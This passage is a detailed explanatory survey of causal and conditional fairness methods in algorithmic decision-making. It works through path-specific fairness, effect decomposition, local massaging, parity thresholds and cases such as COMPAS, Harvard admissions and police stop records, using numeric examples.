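
Chiappa (2019), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, shows how to correct a variable for the unfair part of its causes and keep the rest. Suppose an employer scores staff for promotion. Let A be 1 for women and 0 for men, M the mark from a reference, and L the amount of training a person has had:

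M = 60 − 10A + u

L = 20 − 5A + 0.5M + v

score = M + L − 4A.

The terms u and v represent individual differences. Referees take ten points off women's references and the employer takes another four off their scores, and we judge both deductions unfair. Women also choose less training and lose five points as a result, and we assume this is acceptable. People with better references get more training, so the referees' bias affects training as well.

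Suppose a woman has a reference mark of 58 and a training mark of 46, for a score of 100. The average woman's reference mark is 50, so u = 8. The training equation predicts 44 for her, so v = 2. Without the referees' bias, her reference mark would be 60 + 8 = 68 and her training mark would be 20 − 5 + 34 + 2 = 51. Without the employer's own deduction as well, her score would be 119. The correction removes 19 points of unfair disadvantage, keeps the five-point training deduction we accepted, and still gives her credit for a good reference.

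If the employer instead treated the reference as a proxy, the procedure of Kilbertus and colleagues would produce a score based on L − 0.5M, which leaves out the reference. Chiappa objects that this discards useful information, including the eight points by which this woman's reference exceeded expectations. The objection holds when a variable is relevant to the decision but distorted, as a reference is here. It does not hold when the variable is irrelevant, as an accent would be.

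Chiappa applies the method to the Adult income data, where marital status explains a large part of the gap between women and men. She treats the direct influence of sex and its influence through marital status as unfair, but allows influences through education, occupation and working hours that bypass marital status. The corrected predictions were about 78% accurate, compared with 82.7% for the uncorrected ones. Another method, by Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser, replaces the affected variables with averages and so ignores individual differences such as u and v. Its accuracy was 73.8% even when the fairness constraint was too loose to have any effect.

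All of this depends on the equations being correct. If referees were harsher on some women than on others, u would absorb part of their bias, and the employer would mistake it for a personal quality. Chiappa addresses this by encouraging the inferred qualities to have similar distributions in women and men. But the model assumes that the actual qualities are similarly distributed, rather than learning this from the data.

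### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

An auditor may want to know how much of a gap each kind of path produces. *Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2017) divides a gap into three parts. The direct effect runs from the protected attribute to the decision, the indirect effect runs through mediators, and the spurious effect comes from common causes of the attribute and the decision.

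Zhang and Bareinboim's example of a spurious effect is a company that hires only highly educated people, in a society where education makes people less religious. The company hires believers at a lower rate, although religion has no influence on its decisions. A spurious gap is still real and can be unfair, and they also treat unjustified use of a common cause, which here is education, as a form of discrimination.

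To see how the division works, let W stand for the mediators and Z for the common causes, and define

g(a, b, c) = Σ P(Ŷ = 1 | a, w, z) × P(w | b, z) × P(z | c),

where the sum covers all values w and z. This is the success rate of people whom the decision-maker treats like group a, whose mediators are like those of group b, and whose common causes are like those of group c. We start with g(woman, woman, woman), the women's actual rate, and change one term at a time until we reach the men's rate. Changing the first term gives the direct effect, the second the indirect effect, and the third the spurious effect.

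In the earlier example of a university that is biased only in computer science, the diagram has no common causes, so the 22-point gap has no spurious part. If we start with the women, the direct effect is four points and the indirect effect is 18. If we start with the men and change them into women, the direct effect is 16 points and the indirect effect is six. These are the same unexplained and explained parts that we got in the third section from the men's and women's reference rates. The causal version gives the parts a clear meaning, but we still have to choose a reference.

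In one of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, the total gap was 35 percentage points. It would have fallen to 28 points without the direct effect, 31 without the indirect effect, and 12 without the spurious effect. An official who assumed that direct discrimination was the main problem would have chosen a much less effective policy than one that removed the spurious effect. In another simulation, the total gap was below one point because direct and indirect effects of about 80 points each cancelled each other out.

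The formula for g is valid only if there are no hidden common causes. At the physics and history university, the formula would give a direct effect of zero, even though discrimination within departments produced most of the gap.

### Business necessity sets

The definitions of Kilbertus and colleagues set no limit on how much influence an acceptable path may carry. Suppose women do slightly worse than men on a relevant exam, and a university gives the exam ten times the weight it should have. If the exam is a resolving variable, there is still no unresolved discrimination under these definitions.

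*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, which Bareinboim wrote with Drago Plečko, fills this gap. The modeller first lists the acceptable effects in a "business necessity set", named after a doctrine in American discrimination law. The prediction must exclude the influence of any effect outside the set, and each effect inside it must influence the prediction exactly as much as it influences the real outcome. The university could therefore let the exam widen the group difference in predicted success only as much as it widens the difference in actual success.

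If the set is empty, all three effects must be zero, which implies statistical parity. As the set grows, the requirement moves towards *predictive parity*, which means that people with the same prediction have the same rate of the actual outcome in every group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = a′).

Statistical parity and predictive parity conflict whenever the outcome is associated with the group. Statistical parity requires the prediction to contain no information about the group, while predictive parity requires it to capture all the information about the outcome that group membership provides. Plečko and Bareinboim place the two at opposite ends of a spectrum and use the business necessity set to determine where a decision should fall.

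The claim about the full end of the spectrum needs a qualification, though the claim about the empty end holds. Suppose 80% of one group and 60% of another repay their loans, with no mediators or common causes. A lender that approved 80% of the first group and 60% of the second at random would reproduce the direct effect, so it would pass the test with a full set. Yet 80% of approved borrowers in the first group and 60% in the second would repay, which violates predictive parity. A full set does give predictive parity for the most accurate predictor, because that predictor satisfies both conditions.

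Plečko and Bareinboim tested the idea on Northpointe's COMPAS, the risk tool from the previous section, comparing white and non-white defendants in Broward County, Florida. They treated age and sex as common causes, and earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge as mediators. They imagined a court that allowed only differences due to age and sex, and built corrected predictions to meet that standard. The table shows how many percentage points each effect added to the rate for non-white defendants, with 95% confidence intervals.

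| | Actual reoffending | Northpointe's predictions | Corrected predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | −0.08 (± 2.59) | 6.00 (± 2.96) | −0.72 (± 1.11) |
| Indirect effect | 5.06 (± 1.24) | 7.73 (± 1.53) | 0.25 (± 1.98) |
| Spurious effect | 3.17 (± 1.53) | 3.75 (± 1.58) | 2.75 (± 1.22) |
| Total gap | 8.15 | 17.48 | 2.28 |

Northpointe's predictions fail because their direct and indirect effects are clearly above zero, but the corrected predictions pass. Both sets have a spurious effect close to that of actual reoffending, as the imaginary court required.

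Northpointe would have gained little if a court had put the direct effect in the business necessity set, because that effect would still have to match the effect on actual reoffending, which is about zero. But "direct" here means only that the influence bypasses the variables in the diagram. If the tool also used information about, say, defendants' work or families, the influence of that information would appear in this row.

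Plečko and Bareinboim acknowledge that their choice of business necessity set was arbitrary, so they also tried others. With an empty set, the predictions were closest to statistical parity and furthest from predictive parity. Allowing both the indirect and the spurious effects had the opposite result. Allowing only the differences due to age and sex changed little.

### Exempting a feature but not everything related to it

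Allowing an employer to rely on a coding test does not mean allowing it to use everything correlated with the test. In *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*, Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues try to separate the disparity due to a "critical" feature, such as the test, from the rest. They let the employer use other features too, since these may improve accuracy, but only if those features add no disparity of their own.

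Two of their examples show why this is difficult. Let Z be an applicant's group and U their ability to code. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are unrelated. The critical feature is the score on a biased coding test, which equals Z + U. The employer also reviews samples of each applicant's code, which reveal U.

Suppose the employer ignores the test and hires everyone who is able (U = 1). Group membership has no influence on this decision, and the employer hires half of each group. But among applicants with a test mark of 1, those in group 0 are able and those in group 1 are not, so the employer hires everyone in group 0 and no one in group 1. Conditional statistical parity fails completely in this stratum, although the decision is fair. Comparing people with the same mark is misleading because the same mark indicates different ability in each group.

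Now suppose the employer subtracts the ability score from the test mark. The result is Z, so the employer hires everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. Yet the only path from group to decision runs through the test. If the test is a resolving variable, there is no unresolved discrimination, even though the employer selects purely by group. Dutta and colleagues do not exempt this disparity, because the test alone could not have produced it. Plečko and Bareinboim's rule would not exempt it either, unless the groups' actual performance differed as completely as the hiring decisions do.

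Some disparities do not show up in the overall rates. If an employer shows a job advertisement only to men with good coding skills and women with poor skills, half of each sex may see it, but no skilled woman will.

Dutta and colleagues want a measure of non-exempt disparity to meet six conditions. It should be zero if the group has no influence on the decision. It should be positive if the decision contains information about the group that the critical features lack, and it should detect hidden disparities like the one in the advertising example. If no feature is critical, it should equal the total disparity. It should never increase when another feature becomes critical, and it should be zero when all of them are. Their measure is

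M = min Uni((Z, Uₐ) : (Ŷ, U_b) | X_c),

where Uni is the information about the first pair that is present in the second pair but not in the critical features X_c. The minimum is over all ways of dividing the applicants' unobserved characteristics into two sets, Uₐ and U_b.

This measure meets all six conditions, but calculating it requires the true causal model. Dutta and colleagues prove that no measure based on data alone can meet them all, a result that resembles the theorem of Kilbertus and colleagues. The last condition also seems too generous, because the rule that hires only group 1 would be fully exempt if the employer persuaded everyone that both the coding test and the code review were critical.

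### Who draws the diagram and chooses the labels?

All these methods need a correct diagram, and most also need correct equations. Kilbertus and colleagues list this among the limits of their framework. Kusner and colleagues say that assumptions about counterfactuals are generally impossible to falsify, even with experiments on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same results. They recommend treating such models as provisional, which is sensible advice for researchers, but an employer and a rejected applicant will each have a reason to prefer a different model.

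Even a correct causal diagram does not determine how its variables should be labelled. Suppose some women avoid an engineering department because they expect its staff to treat them badly. We could add the path sex → expected hostility → department → admission. If department is labelled a resolving variable, it blocks this path too, so the more detailed diagram yields the same verdict. To change the verdict, the modeller must stop treating department as resolving, but then any disparity that arises because some women simply preferred English would also count as unfair.

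A path-specific criterion can separate the two paths by marking only the one through expected hostility as unfair. But, as at Berkeley, admissions records don't show how many women stayed away for that reason. Kilbertus and colleagues consider judging every path tedious in practice and think resolving variables and proxies cover most relevant cases. Here, though, the same resolving variable lies on both a fair path and an unfair one.

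## What does it take to enforce parity within strata, and what does it cost?

A university that accepts choice of programme as an explanation still has to ensure parity in its decisions within each programme. If it uses a computer model trained on past decisions, hiding applicants' sex from the model won't ensure this when other information in the records is associated with sex.

### Hiding the protected attribute

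The decision tree that Žliobaitė and colleagues trained without data on sex still discriminated. To calculate by how much, suppose that 80% of women apply to medicine and 80% of men to computer science, and that test scores are spread evenly from 1 to 100 for both sexes. Both programmes have the same standard, but because of the assessors' bias a man needs a score above 65 and a woman needs one above 75.

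The tree uses only each applicant's programme and test score. In the original decisions, everyone who scored above 75 got in, and nobody who scored 65 or less did. Between 66 and 75, all the men and none of the women got in. Since women are 80% of the applicants to medicine, the tree makes the fewest mistakes by rejecting everyone in this range who applied there. For the same reason, it admits everyone in this range who applied to computer science. Its cut-off is therefore 75 for medicine and 65 for computer science, although the assessors had the same standards for both. It admits 27% of women and 33% of men, compared with 25% and 35% originally, so hiding sex narrows the gap only from ten percentage points to six.

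Yet this tree satisfies conditional statistical parity exactly, admitting 25% of each sex in medicine and 35% of each sex in computer science. Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore also require each stratum's admission rate to match the rate it would have had without the bias, which here is 30% in both programmes.

The university could also hide the choice of programme from the model. That would work in this simulation because the programmes have the same standards. But if one programme is harder to enter, a model that doesn't know where people applied will predict badly.

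### Correcting the past decisions

Žliobaitė and colleagues prefer to correct the records before training a model on them. Their main method, *local massaging*, has four steps.

1. Partition the records by the explanatory variable, so that each programme's applicants form a stratum.
2. Set a target admission rate for each stratum, equal to the average of the women's and men's rates.
3. Within each stratum, train a model that estimates everyone's probability of admission, and use it to rank the women and the men separately.
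4. Relabel the cases nearest the boundary between admission and rejection until both sexes reach the target. If the bias favoured men, this means changing the strongest rejected women to "admitted" and the weakest admitted men to "rejected".

At the university that favours men by ten points in both programmes, the target admission rate for medicine is 20%. Massaging relabels 40 of the 800 female applicants to medicine as admitted and ten of the 200 male applicants as rejected. In computer science, it relabels ten women as admitted and 40 men as rejected. In the corrected records, the university admits 24% of women and 36% of men. Žliobaitė and colleagues count the remaining 12-point gap as explained.

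They relabel borderline cases because, in their model of discrimination, bias affects only those cases. In the simulation that matches this example, the 40 relabelled women are those who scored 81 to 85, and the ten relabelled men are those who scored 76 to 80. The corrected records are therefore exactly what a single cut-off of 80 would have produced. The correction is less accurate on real records, because the ranking model learns from the same biased decisions it is supposed to help correct. If assessors undervalued some quality that is more common in women, the ranking would undervalue it too.

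A related method, *local preferential sampling*, keeps the decisions unchanged but changes which cases the model learns from. Near the boundary, it deletes rejected women and duplicates admitted women, and does the reverse for men. The published instructions seem to contain a mistake. They call for deleting and duplicating half as many cases as massaging would relabel, which for the women in medicine means 20 of each. That raises the women's admission rate from 15% to 17.5%, only halfway to the target. Removing one rejection and adding one admission changes the totals exactly as one relabelling does, so the number should not be halved.

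When Žliobaitė and colleagues tested these methods on the Adult income data, the unexplained gap fell almost to zero in every case except massaging with "relationship" as the explanatory variable. Older methods that aim at overall parity overcorrected and reversed the unexplained gap when marital status, age or working hours was the explanatory variable. The local methods did less well on the Dutch census, where few variables are strongly associated with sex.

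Accuracy fell by at most 5%, but "accuracy" means agreement with the original decisions, including the discriminatory ones. In the university example, massaging changes 100 of 2,000 decisions, so a model that reproduced the corrected decisions perfectly would count as 95% accurate. At least some of the measured loss of accuracy therefore comes from removing discrimination.

### Parity for one variable at a time

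Enforcing parity within one set of strata does not guarantee it within another. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Data Release*, imagine a computer science programme that admits 38% of each sex. It admits 30% of women and 36% of men with low test scores, but 50% of women and 40% of men with high scores. Massaging by programme would change nothing, because the two differences cancel in the programme's overall rates.

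Their solution is to draw a causal diagram and compare people who share the same value of every variable that directly influences the decision, apart from the protected attribute. They set a limit of five percentage points on the gap within each of these subpopulations. If the gap is below the limit in all of them, it is also below the limit in every group of any other partition that correctly isolates the direct effect of the protected attribute, because each group's gap is a weighted average of the gaps in the subpopulations.

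To apply this to the Adult data, Zhang and colleagues reduced every variable to two values. This gave 512 possible subpopulations, of which 376 contained at least one person. Men were more than five points ahead in 90 of these and women in 49. After they applied local massaging to each explanatory variable in turn, 97 of the 376 still had a gap that Zhang and colleagues counted as discrimination. With local preferential sampling, 108 did. In the Dutch census, all 12 subpopulations exceeded the limit at first, and four still did after massaging.

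This is a demanding test for a method designed around a single explanatory variable, because each correction can disturb the previous ones. The 97 also shouldn't be read as a count of groups that suffered discrimination, because the subpopulations contain about 173 people on average, few enough for a five-point gap to arise by chance. Still, the result is good evidence that correcting for age, then education, then hours does not produce parity among people who are alike in all three.

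Zhang and colleagues' method changes the decision probabilities in all the subpopulations together, and by as little as possible. It altered 676 records in the Adult data, compared with 31,506 for massaging, partly because it stops when each gap is just under five points, whereas massaging is meant to reduce the gaps to zero.

### Explanatory variables with many values

A bank that regards income as a legitimate explanation could correct its decisions separately in three income bands, but not at thousands of different incomes, because hardly any two applicants would share one. The simplest alternative is to base decisions on income alone, which guarantees parity at every income. But when Ghassemi and colleagues used only the legitimate variables, predictions became much worse.

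Another difficulty arises when the decision is an amount, such as the size of a loan, rather than a yes or no. Suppose that among people with the same income, every woman is offered £10,000, while half of the men are offered nothing and the other half £20,000. The averages are equal, but the bank treats the sexes differently. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore use the *Wasserstein distance*, from the theory of optimal transport. It is the smallest average amount by which the women's offers must change for their distribution to match the men's. Here it is £10,000, because every woman's offer must rise or fall by that amount.

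They then train a model to minimise

average prediction error + λ × conditional disparity.

If λ is zero, training optimizes only for accuracy. Increasing λ puts more weight on parity. Because the model learns from the whole dataset at once, it can use information from large strata when it makes predictions in small ones.

Ghassemi and colleagues propose two versions of the penalty. FairLeap uses their weighted average of the gaps within strata, described earlier. FairBiT measures how much one group's results would have to change to match the other's, and counts any move between strata as an infinite change. This definition is seriously flawed, because if women and men are distributed differently over the strata, something has to move between strata, and the disparity is infinite however fair the decisions are.

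In practice, FairBiT replaces the infinite charge with a large finite one. Ghassemi and colleagues state a theorem that the two versions are then equal, but this holds only if both groups have the same distribution over the strata. At the university that treats the sexes alike, 80% of women and 20% of men apply to medicine. To match the men's distribution, 60% of the women's results have to move from medicine to computer science. Besides a fixed charge for the move, FairBiT's penalty includes 0.6 times the difference between the two programmes' admission rates, or 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, which is the entire gap that programme choice explains. A model could reduce this penalty only by making medicine and computer science equally easy to enter, which conditioning on programme was supposed to make unnecessary. FairLeap's penalty for the same university is correctly zero.

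Ghassemi and colleagues tested their methods on four datasets. The task was to classify people in Adult and a survey of drug use, and to predict a quantity in data on law students and on crime in American communities. They plotted predictive performance against conditional disparity for many settings of each method. On all four datasets, some settings of FairLeap with equally weighted strata were on the frontier, meaning that no other method did better on one measure without doing worse on the other. FairBiT did equally well when judged by its own measure of disparity. These results are partly to be expected, since each method was judged by the quantity it minimises, but each also did well on the other's measure. A method designed for overall parity kept its accuracy but did not enforce conditional parity.

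With both methods, the finished model doesn't need data on anyone's sex or race, which is a practical advantage. But both require the explanatory variable to have separate levels, so an analyst has to divide a continuous variable such as income into bands. If the men in a band mostly have incomes near the top and the women near the bottom, parity within the band may require the bank to treat women better than men with the same income.

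### Different thresholds for different groups

Suppose a court wants to prevent as much violent crime as it can while satisfying a fairness condition. Corbett-Davies and colleagues worked out which rule it should use. Let p be the probability that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and let c be the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented. Each detention then has a net benefit of p − c, and the "immediate utility" of a rule is

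u(d, c) = E[d(X)(p − c)],

where d(X) is again the probability of detention. With no fairness condition, the best rule detains everyone for whom p is at least c, regardless of group. Under conditional statistical parity, the best rule detains people for whom

p ≥ t(g, ℓ),

where the threshold t depends on both the group g and the legitimate factors ℓ. In other words, it can be different for each group in each stratum.

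Parity requires the court to detain the same share of each group within a stratum, and the best way to detain a given share of a group is to detain its riskiest members. If risk is distributed differently in the two groups, the risk threshold for detention therefore differs between them.

For example, suppose c is 0.3 and groups A and B are equally large among defendants with two prior convictions. In this stratum, risk is spread evenly between 0 and 0.6 in group A and between 0 and 0.4 in group B. With a single threshold of 0.3, the court detains 50% of group A and 25% of group B. Under the best rule that satisfies parity, it detains 40% of each group, which requires a threshold of 0.36 for group A and 0.24 for group B. The court would then release a member of group A with a risk of 0.3 but detain a member of group B with the same risk. Its utility in this stratum would fall by about 9%.

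Local massaging also produces two thresholds, but usually not the best ones. Starting from the single threshold, it would detain 37.5% of each group instead of 40%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that its thresholds can be suboptimal even when the original decisions were optimal.

### The Broward County estimates

To measure the downside of enforcing parity in practice, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used records of 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. They trained their own model of the risk of violent reoffending and compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants. Applying a single risk threshold to everyone would have detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white ones. The table, from 2017, compares three fairness conditions with that single threshold. *Predictive equality* means that, among defendants who would not have committed a violent crime, the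 court detains the same share of each racial group.

| Condition | Share of detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
| Predictive equality | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional statistical parity | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here means an estimated risk below the single threshold, even if only just below it. Since the number of detainees is fixed, each low-risk person detained takes the place of someone with a higher estimated risk.

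Parity within strata increased violent crime by an estimated 4%, less than half the increase under overall parity, because it let the court detain more members of a group with more prior convictions. The 4% estimate applies to one choice of strata. Corbett-Davies and colleagues treated prior convictions as the only legitimate factor and sorted them into four bands: none, one or two, three or four, and five or more. They report that the choice of legitimate factors significantly affects the results. If every variable counted as legitimate, requiring parity within strata would not increase violent crime at all.

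The estimates also depend on arrest data, because nobody observes crimes that don't lead to an arrest. If police watch black neighbourhoods more closely, the data will exaggerate the risk of black defendants relative to white ones. Some of the defendants released under parity would then be no more dangerous than those detained, and parity would do less harm than estimated. Corbett-Davies and colleagues raise this problem but consider it less serious for violent crime, where the racial distribution of arrests is consistent with victims' reports. That is a reasonable reply for these figures, but it would not apply to a study that counted arrests for drugs or minor offences.

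Immediate utility also treats every detention as equally harmful, although jailing the only carer of several children does more harm than jailing someone with no dependants. It ignores long-term effects too. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the example of lending, where favouring minorities might eventually produce a better distribution of wealth and repair some of the harm done by earlier underinvestment. These omissions don't show that parity is worth enforcing, but they do mean that the 4% measures only one kind of outcome over two years.

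A single threshold also doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. He detains anyone whose estimated risk of reoffending is above 30%. In both groups, 20% would reoffend. He uses prior arrests to sort black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores white defendants' arrests and rates them all at 20%. His estimates are correct on average for each group, but he detains the black defendants rated at 40% and no white defendants.

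### Policies that everyone might reject

Later work reached a harsher conclusion about causal criteria. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, consider a college that can admit only a limited share of its applicants. It values each admission at

probability of graduating if admitted + λ × (1 if the applicant belongs to an under-represented group, otherwise 0),

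where λ is zero or more and represents the importance of diversity. They prove that if the college adopts any of several causal criteria, including counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness, there is almost always another policy that would produce both more graduates and a more diverse class. "Almost always" has a technical meaning here, namely that the exceptions make up a negligible part of all the possible cases.

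The theorem implies that everyone with a neutral or positive view of both academic preparation and diversity would prefer some other policy to one that meets the criteria, but not that the criteria leave every group of applicants worse off.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, under one prominent definition of fairness, the college has to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their qualifications. Counterfactual fairness illustrates how a criterion can have this effect. Suppose the college knows only applicants' race and test scores. An applicant's chance of admission must equal the chance they would have had as a member of another race, averaged over the scores they might then have had. For the applicants with the highest chance, all their possible counterparts of another race must have that same chance, because an average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does.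 The same is true of the counterparts' own counterparts, and if the possible scores overlap enough, the argument eventually covers everyone.

These theorems concern causal criteria, not conditional statistical parity, although the threshold theorem of 2017 shows that parity within strata also lowers utility. How much they matter depends on what people value. Someone who thinks applicants have a right not to lose a place because of their race, whatever the effect on the number of graduates, need not prefer the alternative policy. And if λ is above zero, the college's best unconstrained policy also sets a lower bar for the under-represented group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues worry that thresholds that differ by race treat equally qualified or equally risky people differently, and this concern applies to that policy too.

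### Choosing permitted variables in insurance

Insurers face the same choice of variables when they set prices. In *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026) apply conditional parity to average premiums. They call the explanatory variables "permitted" and say that each must be legally and ethically acceptable, reflect real differences in expected claims consistently across groups, and not act as a proxy for a protected attribute.

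Their experiments with French motor insurance measure overall parity, not parity within strata, but they show who pays more when parity is enforced. In a dataset of 100,000 policies, a machine-learning model that used all the available information set women's average premium at 74% of men's. Removing sex from the model raised this to 89%. Removing the part of every other variable that was associated with sex raised it to 95%, and a standard measure of prediction error increased by only 1.5%. But young women, who were a lower risk, paid more than their expected claims justified, while young men paid less.

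Age shows the problem with the definition of a permitted variable. Boonen and colleagues found that when they removed sex, the model used age as a proxy for it. But age also predicts claims, since older women in the data were a higher risk than younger ones. By their definition, an insurer should both permit age because it reflects real risk and exclude it because it acts as a proxy.

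## When does controlling for a variable hide discrimination?

Controlling for the wrong variable can hide real discrimination. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, follow the law professor Ian Ayres in calling this included-variable bias. They consider it as important as omitted-variable bias and much less discussed. Omitted-variable bias occurs when an analyst ignores a good reason for a decision, and so may find discrimination where there was none. The usual remedy is to control for more variables, which can introduce included-variable bias.

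Controlling for a variable can hide discrimination when discrimination shaped the variable, when the variable determines who appears in the data, or when the variable is irrelevant to the decision-maker's legitimate aim. It can also hide discrimination when the analyst controls for so much that almost any decision rule would appear fair.

### Variables that discrimination has shaped

Suppose a firm employs 100 men and 100 women who do equally good work. It pays senior staff £60,000 and junior staff £40,000, whatever their sex, but it has promoted 60 of the men and only 30 of the women to the senior grade. The men earn £52,000 on average and the women £46,000. If the firm offers job grade as the explanation, the unexplained gap is zero because men and women in the same grade earn the same, even though the whole £6,000 difference results from discrimination in promotions.

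Job grade is a tainted variable here, meaning that it is partly a product of the discrimination under investigation. Whether a variable is tainted depends on what determines its values. Suppose instead that more men than women hold a qualification that senior posts really require, and that a fair firm would have promoted 45 of the women. Discrimination then accounts for £3,000 of the gap. Controlling for grade gives an unexplained gap of zero and ignoring grade gives £6,000, so both estimates are wrong. The right comparison controls for the qualification, but the firm's records may not include it.

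### The personal rating at Harvard

The economists Peter Arcidiacono and David Card disagreed about such a variable in a lawsuit against Harvard. Students for Fair Admissions, a campaign group, claimed that Harvard discriminated against Asian American applicants. Arcidiacono testified for the group and Card for Harvard. Harvard's admissions officers gave each applicant several ratings, including a "personal rating" for qualities such as kindness, courage and leadership. On average, Asian American applicants had higher academic ratings than white applicants but lower personal ratings.

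Arcidiacono left the personal rating out of his preferred model because he thought applicants' race had influenced it. He found that being Asian American reduced an applicant's chance of admission. Card included the rating because it drew on essays, interviews and references that the other variables did not capture, and he found no statistically significant disadvantage for Asian Americans. Without the rating, Card's model also showed a significant disadvantage.

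In a later paper, Arcidiacono, Josh Kinsler and Tyler Ransom used their preferred model to estimate that Harvard would have admitted Asian American applicants at a 19% higher rate without the penalty. Adding the personal rating to the model reduced the penalty by less than half. So the rating explains only part of the disagreement between the experts, who also differed over, for example, whether to include recruited athletes and the children of alumni.

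Judge Allison Burroughs ruled in 2019 that Harvard had not intentionally discriminated against Asian American applicants. She accepted that they received lower personal ratings than white applicants with similar recorded characteristics. But she was not persuaded that bias among admissions officers was the cause, because teachers' and counsellors' references, for example, might also have differed. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard without resolving the dispute over the rating, holding that universities may not explicitly consider race in admissions decisions.

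Harvard's own officers assigned the personal rating in the same process that led to the decision, whereas test scores come from an outside body. Relying on a model that takes the rating as given is therefore risky. But leaving the rating out would count any real difference in the essays and references, and any bias among the teachers who wrote the references, as discrimination by Harvard. Which model comes closer to the truth depends on why the ratings differed, and the admissions figures alone don't show that.

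### People the police have already stopped

An analyst can control for a variable without putting it into an equation, by using records that cover only people with one value of it. Police records of stops, for example, leave out everyone officers saw but did not stop.

Imagine that officers observe 1,000 white and 1,000 black pedestrians, and that 100 people in each group behave threateningly. The officers stop all of these people. They also stop 300 of the calm black pedestrians but none of the calm white ones. They then use force against some of the people they stopped.

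| | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening people stopped | 100 | 100 |
| of whom officers use force against | 30 | 40 |
| Calm people stopped | 0 | 300 |
| of whom officers use force against | – | 30 |
| Force as a share of stops | 30% | 17.5% |
| Force as a share of everyone observed | 3% | 7% |

The police used force against black people more than twice as often, but someone who had only the records of stops, without details of behaviour, would conclude that the police were gentler with them. This is because the calm people whom the police stopped for no good reason lower the rate of force per stop.

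Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo made this criticism of studies of police violence in 2020. They reanalysed New York police records of about five million stops between 2003 and 2013, which Roland Fryer had used to study race and the use of force. If officers discriminate when they choose whom to stop, the white people in such records tend to pose a greater threat than the black people. They calculated how large the resulting bias would be for a given level of discrimination in stops, and what range of racial effects was compatible with the records. They concluded that the usual comparison can severely understate discrimination or hide it completely.

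Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, reply that such records can still be useful. Their main example is a prosecutor who decides whether to charge each arrested person after reading the officer's report. The arrests may have been discriminatory, but they took place before the prosecutor learned the suspect's race, so the prosecutor's response to race cannot have influenced who was arrested. We can still ask whether the prosecutor would have decided differently if the report had given a different race for the suspect.

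To state the question exactly, let M = 1 for people who pass the first stage, which here means that the police arrested them. Let Y(b, 1) be the prosecutor's decision about an arrested person whom the prosecutor perceives as black, and Y(w, 1) the decision about the same person perceived as white. Gaebler and colleagues want to estimate

E[Y(b, 1) − Y(w, 1) | M = 1],

the average effect of perceived race on charging among people who were arrested. They show that one can estimate this from the records of arrests if two conditions hold. The first, which they call *subset ignorability*, is that among arrested people with the same recorded characteristics, perceived race is unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide in either case. This would fail if prosecutors also saw witness statements that the researcher lacked, and such statements were more common in white suspects' cases. The second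 condition is overlap, meaning that each kind of case must include suspects of both races.

In the example of the 2,000 pedestrians, this method lets the analyst compare threatening people with one another if the records describe behaviour accurately. Officers used force against 40% of the threatening black people and 30% of the threatening white people, which reveals discrimination in the use of force despite the discriminatory stops. The analyst cannot make the same comparison for the 300 calm black people, because the police stopped no calm white people.

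Suppose that officers would have used force against 5% of calm white people if they had stopped any. Officers used force against 70 black people and 30 white people. Ten of the 40 extra cases are among threatening people and are visible in the records. Another 15 occur because officers treat calm black people more harshly after stopping them, and the last 15 occur because officers stop calm black people at all. Gaebler and colleagues would want to measure the first 25 but could estimate only ten from the records. Someone who asks how race affects people on the street would want to count all 40.

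So the dispute is partly about which quantity matters. The reply is convincing for prosecutors, who often work from a file that a researcher can also read. It is weaker for police use of force, where the officer who chose to stop someone usually also wrote the description of the person's behaviour. Gaebler and colleagues suggest their framework may apply even when one person makes both decisions. For example, an officer might stop a driver after glimpsing their skin tone, then form a different impression on reading the name on their licence, though such cases are probably unusual.

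Records of stops can also provide some evidence about the decision to stop. An *outcome test*, which the economist Gary Becker proposed, compares how often decisions turn out to be justified for each group. In the New York records for 2010 and 2011, Jung and colleagues estimated that 2.7% of the white people police stopped were carrying a weapon, compared with 1.5% of the black people and 1.7% of the Hispanic people. This suggests that officers stopped black and Hispanic people on weaker evidence.

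The result of an outcome test is only suggestive, because the test can find a double standard where none exists. Suppose white loan applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. A bank that lends to everyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying applies the same standard to all. Yet 99% of its black borrowers and 95% of its white borrowers will repay, as if the bank had demanded more of black applicants. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) raises the same problem for tests of police decisions when the groups' distributions of risk differ.

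### Variables with no bearing on the aim

In 1955 the Duke Power Company began requiring a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its black employees. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with how well people did the job. Ayres observes that controlling for education would probably have reduced the measured racial disparity, but that this would have been no defence, because the employees were challenging the diploma requirement itself.

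*Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, a later version of the paper by Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, gives a simple model of the case. There are as many black employees as white employees, and the two groups are equally experienced. Only employees with a diploma can be promoted, and their chance of promotion equals the proportion of colleagues with less experience. For example, an employee with a diploma who is more experienced than 60% of the staff has a 60% chance.

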